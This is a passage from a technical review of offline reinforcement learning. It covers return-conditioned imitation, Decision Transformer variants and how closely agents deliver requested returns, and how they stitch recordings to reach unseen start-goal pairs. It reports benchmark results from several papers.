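| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Replacing the simple network with a Decision Transformer gave similar results on gambling and 2048. For Connect Four, the paper's results table lists a score of 0.8 for return conditioning, but its text says the score never exceeds 0.2. The lower figure fits the simple network's score better.

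In the game 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts. On nine D4RL datasets from deterministic robot simulations, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7, so the new labels do little harm when chance plays no part. The value-based method's perfect score on the gambling task is unsurprising, because a value function averages over wins and losses from the start.

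### Keeping luck out of the goal

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, drops the return as the goal. An extra network compresses the next 20 steps of each recording into a vector $z$, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given $z$. The vector may describe what the agent is going to do but not how the world will respond:

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

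MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, training uses an additional network to detect links between $z$ and the rewards and next states, and penalises $z$ for them.

A user can't write such a vector by hand, so at run time the method draws many candidates from a learned distribution, estimates each one's average return with a value network and picks the best. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the agent's true average return if the constraints hold exactly, the networks fit perfectly and the environment responds as it did in the recordings. The result also covers agents without memory when the current state contains everything relevant. Such an agent may combine actions differently from the recordings, as with the two buttons, but it visits each state and takes each action there as often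 as in the recordings, so its average return is the same.

Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the third task of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with 1,000 recordings and values of $\epsilon$ from 10% to 50%. Return conditioning and filtered imitation chose between the two actions at random, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average at every value of $\epsilon$.

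They also used FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent often slips sideways. With 30% random actions in the data, their method and the Decision Transformer performed about equally. With 50%, their method did better at every level of slipperiness, and with 70%, the Decision Transformer was barely better than plain imitation. Good data can hide the luck problem because most of the successes to imitate came from sensible actions.

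Unlike ESPER, Dichotomy of Control handles random rewards and can separate behaviours with the same average return. If trips to the charger and to the shelf both averaged a return of 5, ESPER would give them the same label, and a request for 5 could produce either trip. However, ESPER lets the user ask for a particular average return, whereas Dichotomy of Control always selects the vector with the highest estimated value.

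Both methods lose much of the simplicity that made goal-conditioned imitation attractive. ESPER needs a good model of the environment's transitions, and its groups can differ from one training run to the next. Paster and colleagues warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to the settings, which they tuned separately for each environment. Dichotomy of Control adds an encoder, a distribution over vectors, a value network and the penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still has difficulty with stitching.

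Neither offers an obvious solution when the goal is a state rather than a return. An agent can meaningfully be asked for the average of several returns, but an average of several camera images may not be a meaningful goal. Paster and colleagues did not test visual goals.

Other methods rely on value functions more directly. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some that replace the recorded return with a value estimate and others that keep the return but add estimated action values to the training loss. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recordings of games with random transitions, using value estimates designed to withstand that randomness.

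### How much randomness is harmless?

Many environments are only slightly random. For these, Štrupl and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers upside-down reinforcement learning, goal-conditioned supervised learning and online decision transformers, which keep collecting new data. For any fixed number of training rounds and any tolerance, there is a level of noise below which the agent's success rate is within that tolerance of the best possible. The proof doesn't establish how low the noise must be, or whether it must be lower after more rounds. Štrupl and colleagues derived explicit bounds for unlimited rounds, but only under extra conditions, such as a single best action in every relevant state, or for a version that mixes some random actions into the policy.

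The guarantee also covers only the success rate, not the actions. In one example, two actions both reach the goal. After two rounds without noise, the agent chooses each half the time. With an arbitrarily small amount of noise, the split becomes 75 to 25 or 33 to 67, depending on the kind of noise. The agent still almost always succeeds, but a user who cares which action it takes can't rely on the split staying the same.

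Štrupl and colleagues show that the success rate itself can jump in an environment that is already random. In their one-step task, the agent receives two goals equally often, one reachable and one impossible. After two rounds without noise, it achieves the reachable goal 87.5% of the time. An arbitrarily small amount of noise changes this to 94.7% or 92.3%, depending on the kind of noise. The noise makes the impossible goal barely possible, which gives the network examples of how to reach it. These examples change what the agent does when it receives that goal, and the resulting episodes become training data for the reachable goal in the next round. The jump is an improvement here, but it shows that small errors in a simulator can have large effects.

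Extra rounds can also hurt performance. In a simulated random walk with moderate noise, performance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. Brun and Sun proved that repeated success conditioning converges to the best available policy, but their proof is for an agent that trains only on episodes that achieved the goal it was pursuing. Upside-down reinforcement learning also relabels the failures, which mixes behaviour meant for one goal into the training data for another.

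### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Sometimes chance fixes a fact before the episode starts, and the operators know this fact but the agent doesn't. In the prize-and-frog example, a sequence model chooses a box at random, then treats its choice as evidence that the box contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues show how this error builds up over time in a task with five slot machines.

One machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that doesn't know which machine is best then imitates the expert for twenty rounds.

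Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The best machine fails 25% of the time and the others 75%, so the loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one of the others, to a third of what they were. But an agent that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The odds therefore double, and the agent becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run, an agent with this error chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. Two of the three runs with the error settled on a wrong machine, while all three runs with the correct update ended up mostly on the best one.

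Ortega and colleagues point out that a requested goal can cause the same error. Suppose a crate blocks A2 on some days, and the operators could see it but the robot can't. Every recording of a three-move trip from B1 to the charger comes from a day without the crate. A robot that asks for the charger in three moves therefore acts as if A2 were free, although its request doesn't affect whether the crate is there.

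ESPER and Dichotomy of Control don't solve this problem, because both assume that an action has the same consequences for the agent as it had in the recordings. In the example with the prize and the frog, every recorded choice led to the prize, so ESPER would give both boxes the highest label. The agent would still find the frog half the time.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the agent act during training, asking the expert what they would have done in its place, and training the agent on the answer. This is impossible with a fixed log, because when the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a day when the hidden fact was different. Even a log with every possible sequence wouldn't help without assumptions about what the operators knew. The problem disappears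 if developers can record whatever the operators saw and show it to the agent.

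## Does the agent deliver the return it was asked for?

A game company may want one model that can play like a beginner, a club player or an expert. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) suggests setting the level through the target return. This works only if the agent scores roughly what the user requests. *Target alignment* is how closely the achieved return matches the requested one.

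### Measuring target alignment

Researchers measure how well an agent delivers the requested return by choosing a series of targets, running many episodes at each, and plotting the achieved return against the requested one. If the two always match, the points fall on a diagonal line. The table shows average results for three hypothetical agents, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

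| Requested | Calibrated | Ordered but biased | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 52 | 95 |
| 40 | 39 | 63 | 96 |
| 60 | 61 | 74 | 94 |
| 80 | 78 | 85 | 96 |
| 100 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Mean error | 1.8 | 15.6 | 37.2 |

Someone who has seen the biased agent's curve can correct for the bias, for example by requesting 60 to get 74. No correction helps with the flat agent, because it behaves the same way whatever return is requested.

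All three agents have a best score of 96, so they look the same on a benchmark that reports only the best score, as most do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that the initial target is usually set above the maximum theoretical return so that the model will score as high as it can.

A single error figure can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the agent responds to the target. An agent that scored 60 at all five targets would have a mean error of 24, while one that overshot every target by 30 points would have a higher error of 30, even though only the second agent responds to what the user asked for. Averaging returns over episodes can hide large errors in individual episodes. If an agent scores 0 in half its episodes and 100 in the rest, its average return exactly matches a target of 50. Tanaka and colleagues therefore define the error as the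 expected absolute difference between target and return in a single episode, which is 50 points for this agent.

All of these measurements require running the agent. A developer who has only logged data needs a simulator or a safe trial period to draw the curve and find out whether the target works.

### Does the Decision Transformer follow its target?

Chen and colleagues plotted achieved return against requested return for the original Decision Transformer in 2021. They reported that the two were "highly correlated" on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker.

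Five years later, Yang and Zhang reported almost the opposite for HalfCheetah in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. They tested about 125 targets, spaced 100 reward points apart from a random policy's return to an expert's, and ran 30 episodes at each. The model barely responded to the target.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they used different data and different ranges of target returns. Chen and colleagues plotted their robot curves using medium-replay data, which records the training history of an improving agent, and their HalfCheetah targets stopped at about 50. Yang and Zhang used targets up to 100 for every dataset, including the medium data, which came from a half-competent policy. Plain imitation of the medium HalfCheetah data scores about 43, so more than half of their targets for that dataset probably exceed any return in it.

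The error measure is the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores, which gives large misses extra weight. In this sweep, an agent that always scored 43 would have an error of 29.7. An agent that matched every request up to 43, the top of the recorded range, and scored 43 on all higher requests would still have an error of 24.8. The Decision Transformer's error on the medium data was 29.2, close to that of the agent that always scored 43, but perfect control within the recorded range would have lowered it by only 4.4.

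Tanaka and colleagues chose targets within the range of the data. They excluded the top and bottom 5% of recorded returns and spaced seven targets evenly over the rest, scaling the lowest target to 0 and the highest to 100. On this scale, an agent that always scored 50 would have a mean error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's error on HalfCheetah was 7.2 with medium-replay data and 36.9 with medium data. It followed the target fairly well when the data contained many different returns, as in 2021, and hardly at all when most of the recorded returns were similar.

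Training on varied data does not always make an agent deliver the return it was asked for. On the medium-replay data for Ant, a four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer overshot all seven targets, and its return-to-go fell in an almost straight line to far below zero. A model that used its return-to-go would have slowed down as the number approached zero. Tanaka and colleagues found that in the model's first layer, the token that predicts the action gave most of its attention to states and very little to returns. Attention weights sum to one, so more weight on states leaves less for returns. A low weight doesn't prove that a token has no influence, but the overshooting also suggests that the model made little use of the target.

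### Making the target harder to ignore

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer removes the returns from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. In cross-attention, the states and actions attend only to the returns. The network also rescales and shifts each state and action token according to the return-to-go at the same timestep, much as the decoupled Decision Transformer does with its latest target.

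This method reduced the average error by 44.6% on the simulated robots and 65.5% on four Atari games compared with the Decision Transformer, though most of the Atari improvement comes from one game, Qbert. On the four robots with medium-replay data, removing the rescaling raised the error more than removing the cross-attention. On HalfCheetah, the error fell from 7.2 to 1.8 with medium-replay data but only from 36.9 to 36.3 with medium data. Nearly every recording in the medium data has the same return, and a better way of feeding the target to the model can't make up for that.

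### Requests above the highest recorded return

Chen and colleagues found that their model could sometimes beat the best episode in its data when they asked for a higher return. Their example was the Atari game Seaquest, where the model had much room to improve, scoring only 2.5 compared with a professional gamer's 100.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the Decision Transformer with the small network of Emmons and colleagues. With medium-replay data for the Walker robot, the small network followed its target up to about the highest return in the data, then its score dropped steeply, while the Decision Transformer's score held steady. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that attention allowed the transformer to ignore an unfamiliar target, whereas the small network had to use it. To test this, they merged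 each return with its state into a single token, so that the transformer could no longer attend to one without the other. The modified model responded strongly to its target but also broke down when the target was too high, so the original's insensitivity had been protecting it from such targets.

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer may have the same problem. On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, its error was 1.8 for targets within the recorded range. When Yang and Zhang retrained it and tested it on a range of targets up to expert level, its error was 50.2, the largest of the six methods they compared. The two errors are on different scales, but 50.2 is large on its own scale, since an agent that scored 10 at every target would have had a slightly smaller error. Failure on targets above the recorded range would explain this.

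If no recording matches the request, the agent can sensibly fall back on behaving as in the best recordings. Nguyen and colleagues train the small network to do this. In the recordings with the top 5% of returns, they add a random amount to the return-to-go so that it exceeds every return in the log, and still train the network to predict the recorded action. They also give recordings with high returns more weight. On the walking and running robots, the two changes together raised the small network's score by 18%, and the weighting alone raised the Decision Transformer's score by 8%. The agent still doesn't deliver the requested return, but an excessive request no longer ruins its behaviour.

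### Penalising the wrong order

Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains the network so that requesting a higher return does not lead to an action with a lower estimated value. The estimates come from a value function $Q(s,a)$, or *critic*.

For each stretch of a recording, the method draws a random number $\delta$, which may be positive or negative, and adds it to every return-to-go in the window. The network predicts an action $\hat a_i$ from the original window and an action $\hat a_i^\delta$ from the altered one. Let $d_i = Q(s_i, \hat a_i^\delta) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$ be the resulting change in estimated value. The penalty is

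$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \begin{cases} |d_i| & \text{if } d_i \text{ and } \delta \text{ have opposite signs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the usual error in predicting the recorded actions and states, plus $\lambda L_{\text{align}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot at B2 turned left for a return-to-go of 6 and right for 9. The critic's estimated value is 8 for turning left, because that leads to the charger, and 2 for turning right. Raising the request would therefore lower the estimated value by 6, so the penalty would be 6. If the robot instead turned right for 6 and left for 9, there would be no penalty.

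The penalty concerns only the order, so a network that turned left for every request would also avoid it, as would one that delivered 70 when asked for 40 and 80 when asked for 60. The network has to learn the scale from the recorded actions.

The critic also needs care. If it learns only from the log, it rates each action by what the operators did next, which may have been mediocre. After an initial phase of this kind, Q-ALIGN DT keeps training the critic together with the policy $\pi$, using the target

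$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{i+1},\, \pi(s_{i+1}, \hat R_{i+1} + \Delta)\big)$$

Here $\gamma = 0.99$ gives slightly less weight to later rewards, and $\Delta$ is a fixed bonus added to the return-to-go. The critic therefore estimates an action's value as if the agent will aim somewhat higher afterwards than the operators did. To limit overestimation, the method trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for the next step.

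When Yang and Zhang froze the critic after the initial phase, the average error on the medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot collapsed within the first few steps and earned almost nothing. A modest return requires competent but restrained behaviour.

The next table gives averages over nine datasets from three simulated robots. QT and QCS are earlier transformers that use a critic to raise their scores.

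| Method | Best score | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

Q-ALIGN DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had the lowest on the other two. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which reduced the error from 21.4 to 12.8 when added to a plain Decision Transformer. An extra convolution layer reduced it further, to about 9.

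On HalfCheetah with medium data, Q-ALIGN DT had an error of 12.4 and a best score of 65, compared with 43 for plain imitation. An agent that matched every request up to 65 and scored 65 on every higher request would have an error of about 12, so Q-ALIGN DT's error is roughly what its limit of 65 alone would cause.

When the return an agent achieves closely matches the return requested, the target can also be used to control other behavior. HalfCheetah earns more reward the faster it runs, so Yang and Zhang used the return to request particular speeds, although they had not trained the model for that task. Over 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT lost 142 points for deviating from the requested speed, compared with 765 for the Decision Transformer. They call this zero-shot transfer, but they first tried 40 candidate returns for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, then interpolated between the best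 return for each. With only five candidates for each speed, Q-ALIGN DT lost 159 points.

Yang and Zhang also prove that as the target grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT picks the action with the highest estimated value. This would rule out the breakdown that Nguyen and colleagues observed, but the proof assumes that the log contains every possible action in every state. No log of continuous motor commands does, and even the delivery robot's log has no move from B2 to B3. The theorem also takes the critic's estimates as given, so if the critic overrates an action enough to rank it first, an extreme target makes the agent pick that action.

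### Why maximising value removes control

QT and QCS outscored the Decision Transformer by about 14 points but followed their targets much less closely. QT's loss shows why. For target $R$ and recorded action $a$, it is

$$\lVert \pi(s,R) - a \rVert^2 - \eta\, Q\big(s, \pi(s,R)\big)$$

The first term trains the agent to imitate the recordings, so it depends on the target. The second rewards actions with a high estimated value and favours the same action for every target. The more weight $\eta$ the second term has, the less the agent's responses vary with the target.

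Suppose the action is a speed between 0 and 1, and recordings with the requested return have speed $t$. Let the estimated value be highest at full speed and fall with the squared distance from it, so that $Q = -(1-a)^2$. The loss is then smallest at

$$a = \frac{t + \eta}{1 + \eta}$$

With $\eta = 0$, speeds follow the request exactly. With $\eta = 4$, a request that calls for a speed of 0.2 produces 0.84, and one that calls for 0.6 produces 0.92. Requests that call for higher speeds still produce higher speeds, but the range of speeds shrinks by four fifths.

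On Walker with medium-expert data, QT had an alignment error of 63.7. An agent that scored 107 at every target would have the same error. QT's best score on that dataset was 112.6, so it seems to have performed close to its best regardless of the target return.

Q-ALIGN DT avoids this because its penalty drops to zero once the order is right. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that kept rewarding the network for widening the gap. The best score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on the hopping robot and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker, probably because the extra reward pushed the network towards actions whose value the critic could not estimate reliably.

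### Checking candidates before acting

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use the critic while the agent is running. Their model, Doctor, has a transformer that learns to fill in hidden parts of recorded trajectories, with an output for actions and another for values. At each step it does the following:

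1. Draw 300 targets at random from a narrow band around the requested return $g$. The band extends 5% of the highest recorded return in each direction.
2. Generate a candidate action $a_i$ for each target.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate and execute the one for which $|Q(h,a_i) - g|$ is smallest, where $h$ is the recent history.
4. Subtract the reward from the target, adjust for discounting and repeat.

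If the user requests a higher return than any candidate can deliver, Doctor picks the candidate with the highest value, because that value is closest to the request. In this case it acts like an ordinary reward maximiser, but it does not aim for the maximum when the request is lower.

Pei and colleagues prove that the true value of the chosen action differs from the request by at most the distance between the request and the closest candidate's true value, plus twice the critic's largest error on the candidates. The error counts twice because the critic can overestimate one candidate and underestimate another. Suppose the request is 50, two candidates are truly worth 50 and 58, and the critic can be off by 4. It may estimate both at 54, and the agent may pick the one that is 8 points too high. Drawing more candidates reduces the distance to the closest one but not the critic's error.

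The bound covers only a single decision. The critic's estimate assumes that the agent will then act as in the better recordings, but an agent with a low target is not supposed to do that. Pei and colleagues expect alignment over whole episodes to be generally closer, though they do not guarantee it.

Doctor was tested on poorly covered requests by removing the highest-return recordings from the medium-replay data for the hopping robot and Walker. Its returns stayed closer to the requested ones than those of the Decision Transformer and a similar masked model without the value check. When the request exceeded every return left in the data, Doctor tended to choose high-value actions. On the hopping robot, raising the number of candidates from 2 to 300 brought the achieved returns closer to the requested ones.

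They also removed the value check from Doctor itself and trained on the medium data. The mean errors, with their variation between three training runs, were:

| Robot | Without value check | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 ± 5.1 | 16.2 ± 5.8 |
| Hopper | 12.9 ± 2.7 | 10.4 ± 3.3 |
| Walker | 28.6 ± 7.3 | 12.0 ± 8.1 |

The check made a large difference on HalfCheetah and Walker. On Hopper, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

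Agents can still overshoot low targets. In a maze where the agent earns more the closer it is to the goal, Doctor returned 80.2 for a target of 80, 46.9 for a target of 40, and 37.8 for a target of 10. Its return fell with the target, but not by enough at the low end.

### A return target in a simulated clinic

Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor on EpiCare, a simulator of long-term medical treatment. Each patient has a disease state that the agent can't observe, so it chooses treatments based on symptoms. An episode ends when the patient goes into remission, has an adverse event, or runs out of time for treatment. Remission earns a reward, and an adverse event brings a penalty of the same size. Until the episode ends, each step deducts points for the treatment and the remaining symptoms. The log comes from a simulated clinician who avoids treatments that would worsen symptoms already near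 a danger threshold.

The moderate target was 40% of the highest recorded return and the aggressive target 80%. Compared with plain imitation, Doctor raised the return by 22% at the moderate target and reduced adverse events by 52%. At the aggressive target, it raised the return by 65% and reduced adverse events by 40%. Moving from the moderate to the aggressive target thus increased the return by about a third and adverse events by a quarter. The Decision Transformer and the masked model barely responded to the change in target.

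This control is useful, but two targets can show only that the higher target produced the higher return. Doctor's percentages are relative to imitation, not to the returns the user requested. EpiCare is also random, so part of Doctor's advantage may come from its critic averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

The return combines benefits and harms in one number. A user who wants to limit adverse events separately could add a second target for their cost, but the log then needs recordings that meet both targets. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to this case. In its bound, coverage is the share of recordings that achieve both the requested return and the requested cost. This share can be tiny even when high returns and low costs are each common in the log.

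### When the critic is wrong

Q-ALIGN DT and Doctor both improve on plain conditioning because a critic can combine information from many recordings. But the critic learns from the same log as the policy, so its estimates are least reliable where recordings are scarce, which is also where the policy most needs correction.

Yang and Zhang measured how well the critic's estimates ranked actual returns, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.94 on the hopping robot, which earns rewards at every step, but only 0.36 and 0.26 in two AntMaze tasks, where the reward comes only at the goal. A penalty for the wrong order can't help much if the critic often gets the order wrong. They reported alignment errors only for the walking, running and hopping robots, so we don't know how well Q-ALIGN DT follows its target in the mazes.

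Even strong random noise added to the critic during training lowered the best score on Walker only from 95.1 to 90.7. This is encouraging, but random errors tend to cancel out over many updates. A critic that consistently overrates an action because it appears in the log only in lucky episodes would push the policy toward that action every time. The noise test also measured best scores, which can stay high even when the target return no longer controls the return the agent achieves.

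Q-ALIGN DT and Doctor are sensitive to different critic errors. If a critic overestimated every value by 20%, it would still rank actions correctly, and Q-ALIGN DT's penalty would apply in the same cases. Doctor compares the critic's estimate with the requested return, so when asked for 80 it would choose an action worth about 67.

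## Can the agent reach a goal from a start never paired with it in the data?

The delivery robot's log contains both moves needed to get from A1 to the charger at A3, but no single recording visits both squares, so the robot has to stitch recordings together. Goal-conditioned imitation has no built-in way to pass information between recordings, and early results were mixed on whether it could stitch anyway. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer produced shortest paths after training on random walks, but a Decision Transformer that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested in a maze failed to join two recordings.

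### Why more data doesn't supply the missing pair

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to five states. One operator always goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another always goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. Each makes half the recordings. The user puts the agent in state 2 and asks for state 4. The log contains both necessary moves, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, but neither operator makes the whole trip.

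A million recordings would include half a million trips from state 2, all ending at state 5. In the formula for the ideal conditioned policy, the correction for this start and goal stays 0/0 however large the log is. More recordings would eventually cover a rare high return, but never this pair.

The gap is easy to overlook because an imitator trained on all the recordings without a goal visits every state as often as the two operators do on average. But it turns each way half the time at state 3, and half of its trips from state 2 end at state 4. Each operator keeps one purpose for a whole recording, whereas the imitator in effect acts like a randomly chosen operator at each step.

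Ghugare and colleagues use this imitator as their yardstick. Let $\beta_h$ be the policy of operator $h$, $\beta$ the policy of the goal-free imitator, and $f(s,g)$ the rate at which the agent under test gets from $s$ to $g$. They define *combinatorial generalisation* by the difference

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\beta}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{pairs the imitator connects}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\beta_h}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{pairs a single operator connects}}$$

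A large negative value means the agent succeeds on the recorded start-goal pairs but not on the new ones. An agent that fails on every pair scores zero, so the success rates matter too.

Researchers also use "stitching" for finding a good route that is rare in the data, and for improving on the behaviour policy several times over. The definition excludes both because it covers only routes that no operator would complete, even with unlimited recordings.

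### Right for the wrong reason

An agent trained by imitation sometimes reaches a goal from a start never paired with it in the data. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers, which differed only in their random initial settings, on a similar five-state world. Three reached the goal because they had learned to go up from the start state whatever the goal was. The other seven failed because they had learned to go right for that goal whatever the state was. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but only the first happened to work for the new pair of start and goal. When the researchers changed the data so that the best move from the start state depended on the goal, all ten failed. In a seven-state world, the same kind of change reduced the successes from ten out of ten to none.

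The delivery robot could benefit from the same luck. All ten recordings from A1 begin with a move up, so a network that ignores the goal there still makes the right first move towards the charger. At A2, a network that receives only the current square has examples to follow, since every recording with A3 as its goal goes up from there. A network that also receives the history has no example of reaching A2 from A1 with A3 as the goal, and it may turn right, as every recording that arrives from A1 does. A robot given a familiar instruction in a scene never paired with it faces a similar risk.

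### A benchmark that rarely tested stitching

For years, the D4RL mazes were the standard test of stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in these tests already appeared in the training data. The recorded agent's direction also depended largely on its location. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, it always moved right. An agent could therefore score well without stitching. This may explain some of the good results for goal-conditioned imitation, such as the score of 53.5 that Emmons and colleagues' small network achieved in AntMaze when given the target location.

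They rebuilt the datasets for three mazes, each in a version with a rolling ball and a version with a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy travelled between random points within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The tests paired starts in one region with goals in another. Both the Decision Transformer and the small network performed poorly. In the ball mazes, training the Decision Transformer on 10 million steps, ten times as much data, barely helped, and adding layers had no effect.

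### Making the missing pairs

If the missing pairs are the problem, one remedy is to manufacture them. Ghugare and colleagues' *temporal data augmentation* does this without a value function:

1. Sort all recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw an ordinary training example: a state $s$, the recorded action $a$ and a later state $g$ from the same recording.
3. With 50% probability, pick a random state $w$ from the same cluster as $g$. It can come from any recording.
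4. Pick a state $\tilde g$ that comes after $w$ in that recording, and use it as the goal in place of $g$.
5. Train the network to predict $a$ from $s$ and $\tilde g$.

In the grid, one ordinary example is "at A1, with goal A2, move up". A trip to the charger also passes through A2 and later reaches A3. The new example is "at A1, with goal A3, move up", which was missing from the log.

Across ten environments, the method improved performance by up to a factor of 2.5. It raised the small network's success rate in five of the six mazes. It also helped the small network on all four tasks with image observations, and the Decision Transformer on three of them. One of these four tasks used returns as goals. Two policies each collected a different key for a reward of 1, and the user asked for a return of 2, which no recording had achieved.

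The augmentation sometimes produces bad examples. A trip to the shelf might supply "at A2, with goal B2, move right". Trips to the charger also pass through B2 and later reach A3, so the augmentation can produce "at A2, with goal A3, move right", which teaches the robot to leave a square next to the charger and come back. The clusters also need a sensible measure of distance, because two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be far apart by any route the robot can take. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* that a Decision Transformer trained with this augmentation often produced paths that crossed walls.

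Each augmented example also joins only two recordings. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, if nearby states have similar futures, one round of augmentation approximates a policy that switches operators once per trip. A goal that requires two switches can still be missing from the training examples.

### Does stitching need temporal-difference learning?

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) points out that trajectories never cross exactly in most realistic tasks, although the textbook picture of stitching has two trajectories meeting at a shared state. An ant on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room hardly ever does. To stitch in such tasks, even temporal-difference learning depends on the network giving similar values to similar states. If stitching depends largely on this generalization,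 a value function trained another way might stitch too.

They tested this with *Monte Carlo* methods, which train a value function on the outcomes that episodes actually reached instead of on its own estimates for the next step. The agent lives on a grid without walls and has to carry boxes to target squares. Two designs keep certain combinations out of the assigned training tasks:

| | Quarters | Few-to-Many |
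|---|---|---|
| Training | Carry all boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter | Some boxes start on their targets; carry the rest |
| Test | Carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter | No box starts on its target; carry them all |
| Possible solution | Two familiar trips through an adjacent quarter | The familiar skill, applied to more boxes |

In Quarters with one box on a six-by-six grid, the standard temporal-difference agent DQN did almost perfectly on both the training and the test task, while the two Monte Carlo agents did much worse on the test task. DQN's advantage shrank as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it succeeded in 0% of tests. Many failures began when the agent carried one box towards the final quarter too early, which left the boxes spread over quarters in a way it had never seen in training. In these cases the agent again faced covariate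 shift, as well as an unfamiliar pair of start and goal.

In Few-to-Many, the agent can complete the test without leaving familiar arrangements, and the Monte Carlo methods did stitch. One of them, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), still performed well with four boxes after training on tasks that required it to move only three. In a version with three boxes, one already in place during training, four of the five agents did nearly as well on the test as in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the exception, a Monte Carlo version of DQN, explored too little.

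They then enlarged the value networks from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. This raised test performance for both types of method, and they conclude that network size matters more than the choice of method. But they tested size only in Few-to-Many, where the choice of method mattered least, so it is still unknown whether a larger network would fix the Monte Carlo agents' poor performance in Quarters.

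These results are only indirect evidence about offline imitation. The agents gathered 500 million steps of their own experience and chose actions by comparing a learned critic's estimates, whereas a goal-conditioned imitator collects no experience and has no critic. An exploring agent that happened to move all three boxes would also have recorded the kind of start-goal pair the design was meant to withhold, and hindsight relabelling would have turned it into training data. In Ghugare and colleagues' offline tests, by contrast, extra layers did not improve the Decision Transformer's performance.

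### Offline results on OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is now a standard benchmark for offline goal-reaching, with 85 datasets in eight types of environment. Its "navigate" datasets contain long trips to goals, while its "stitch" datasets contain only short fragments that an agent has to combine to reach distant goals.

*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) compares goal-conditioned imitation with several value-based methods. GCIQL learns a value function for reaching goals and derives a policy from it. HIQL uses its value function to choose an intermediate target, which a second policy pursues. The paper's method, CoGHP, is a sequence model that generates a chain of intermediate targets, starting with the farthest, and then the action. CoGHP imitates the recordings but gives more weight to steps that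 a value function rates as progress. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Imitation | GCIQL | HIQL | CoGHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 29 | 71 | 96 | 97 |
| AntMaze, large | 24 | 34 | 91 | 90 |
| AntMaze, giant | 0 | 0 | 65 | 78 |
| Arrange one cube | 8 | 99 | 41 | 97 |
| Arrange three cubes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 42 |
| Drawer, window and locks | 5 | 51 | 38 | 78 |

Imitation came last or tied for last in every row. Missing start-goal pairs can't fully explain this, because the three AntMaze rows use navigate data, which contain direct trips to goals. Imitation also copies any detours and mistakes in the recordings. In the giant maze, GCIQL failed just as completely, so a value function doesn't guarantee success over long distances.

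The stitch datasets isolate the problem better. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, report results for value-based and planning methods on both kinds of data, though not for plain imitation. These are the success rates in AntMaze:

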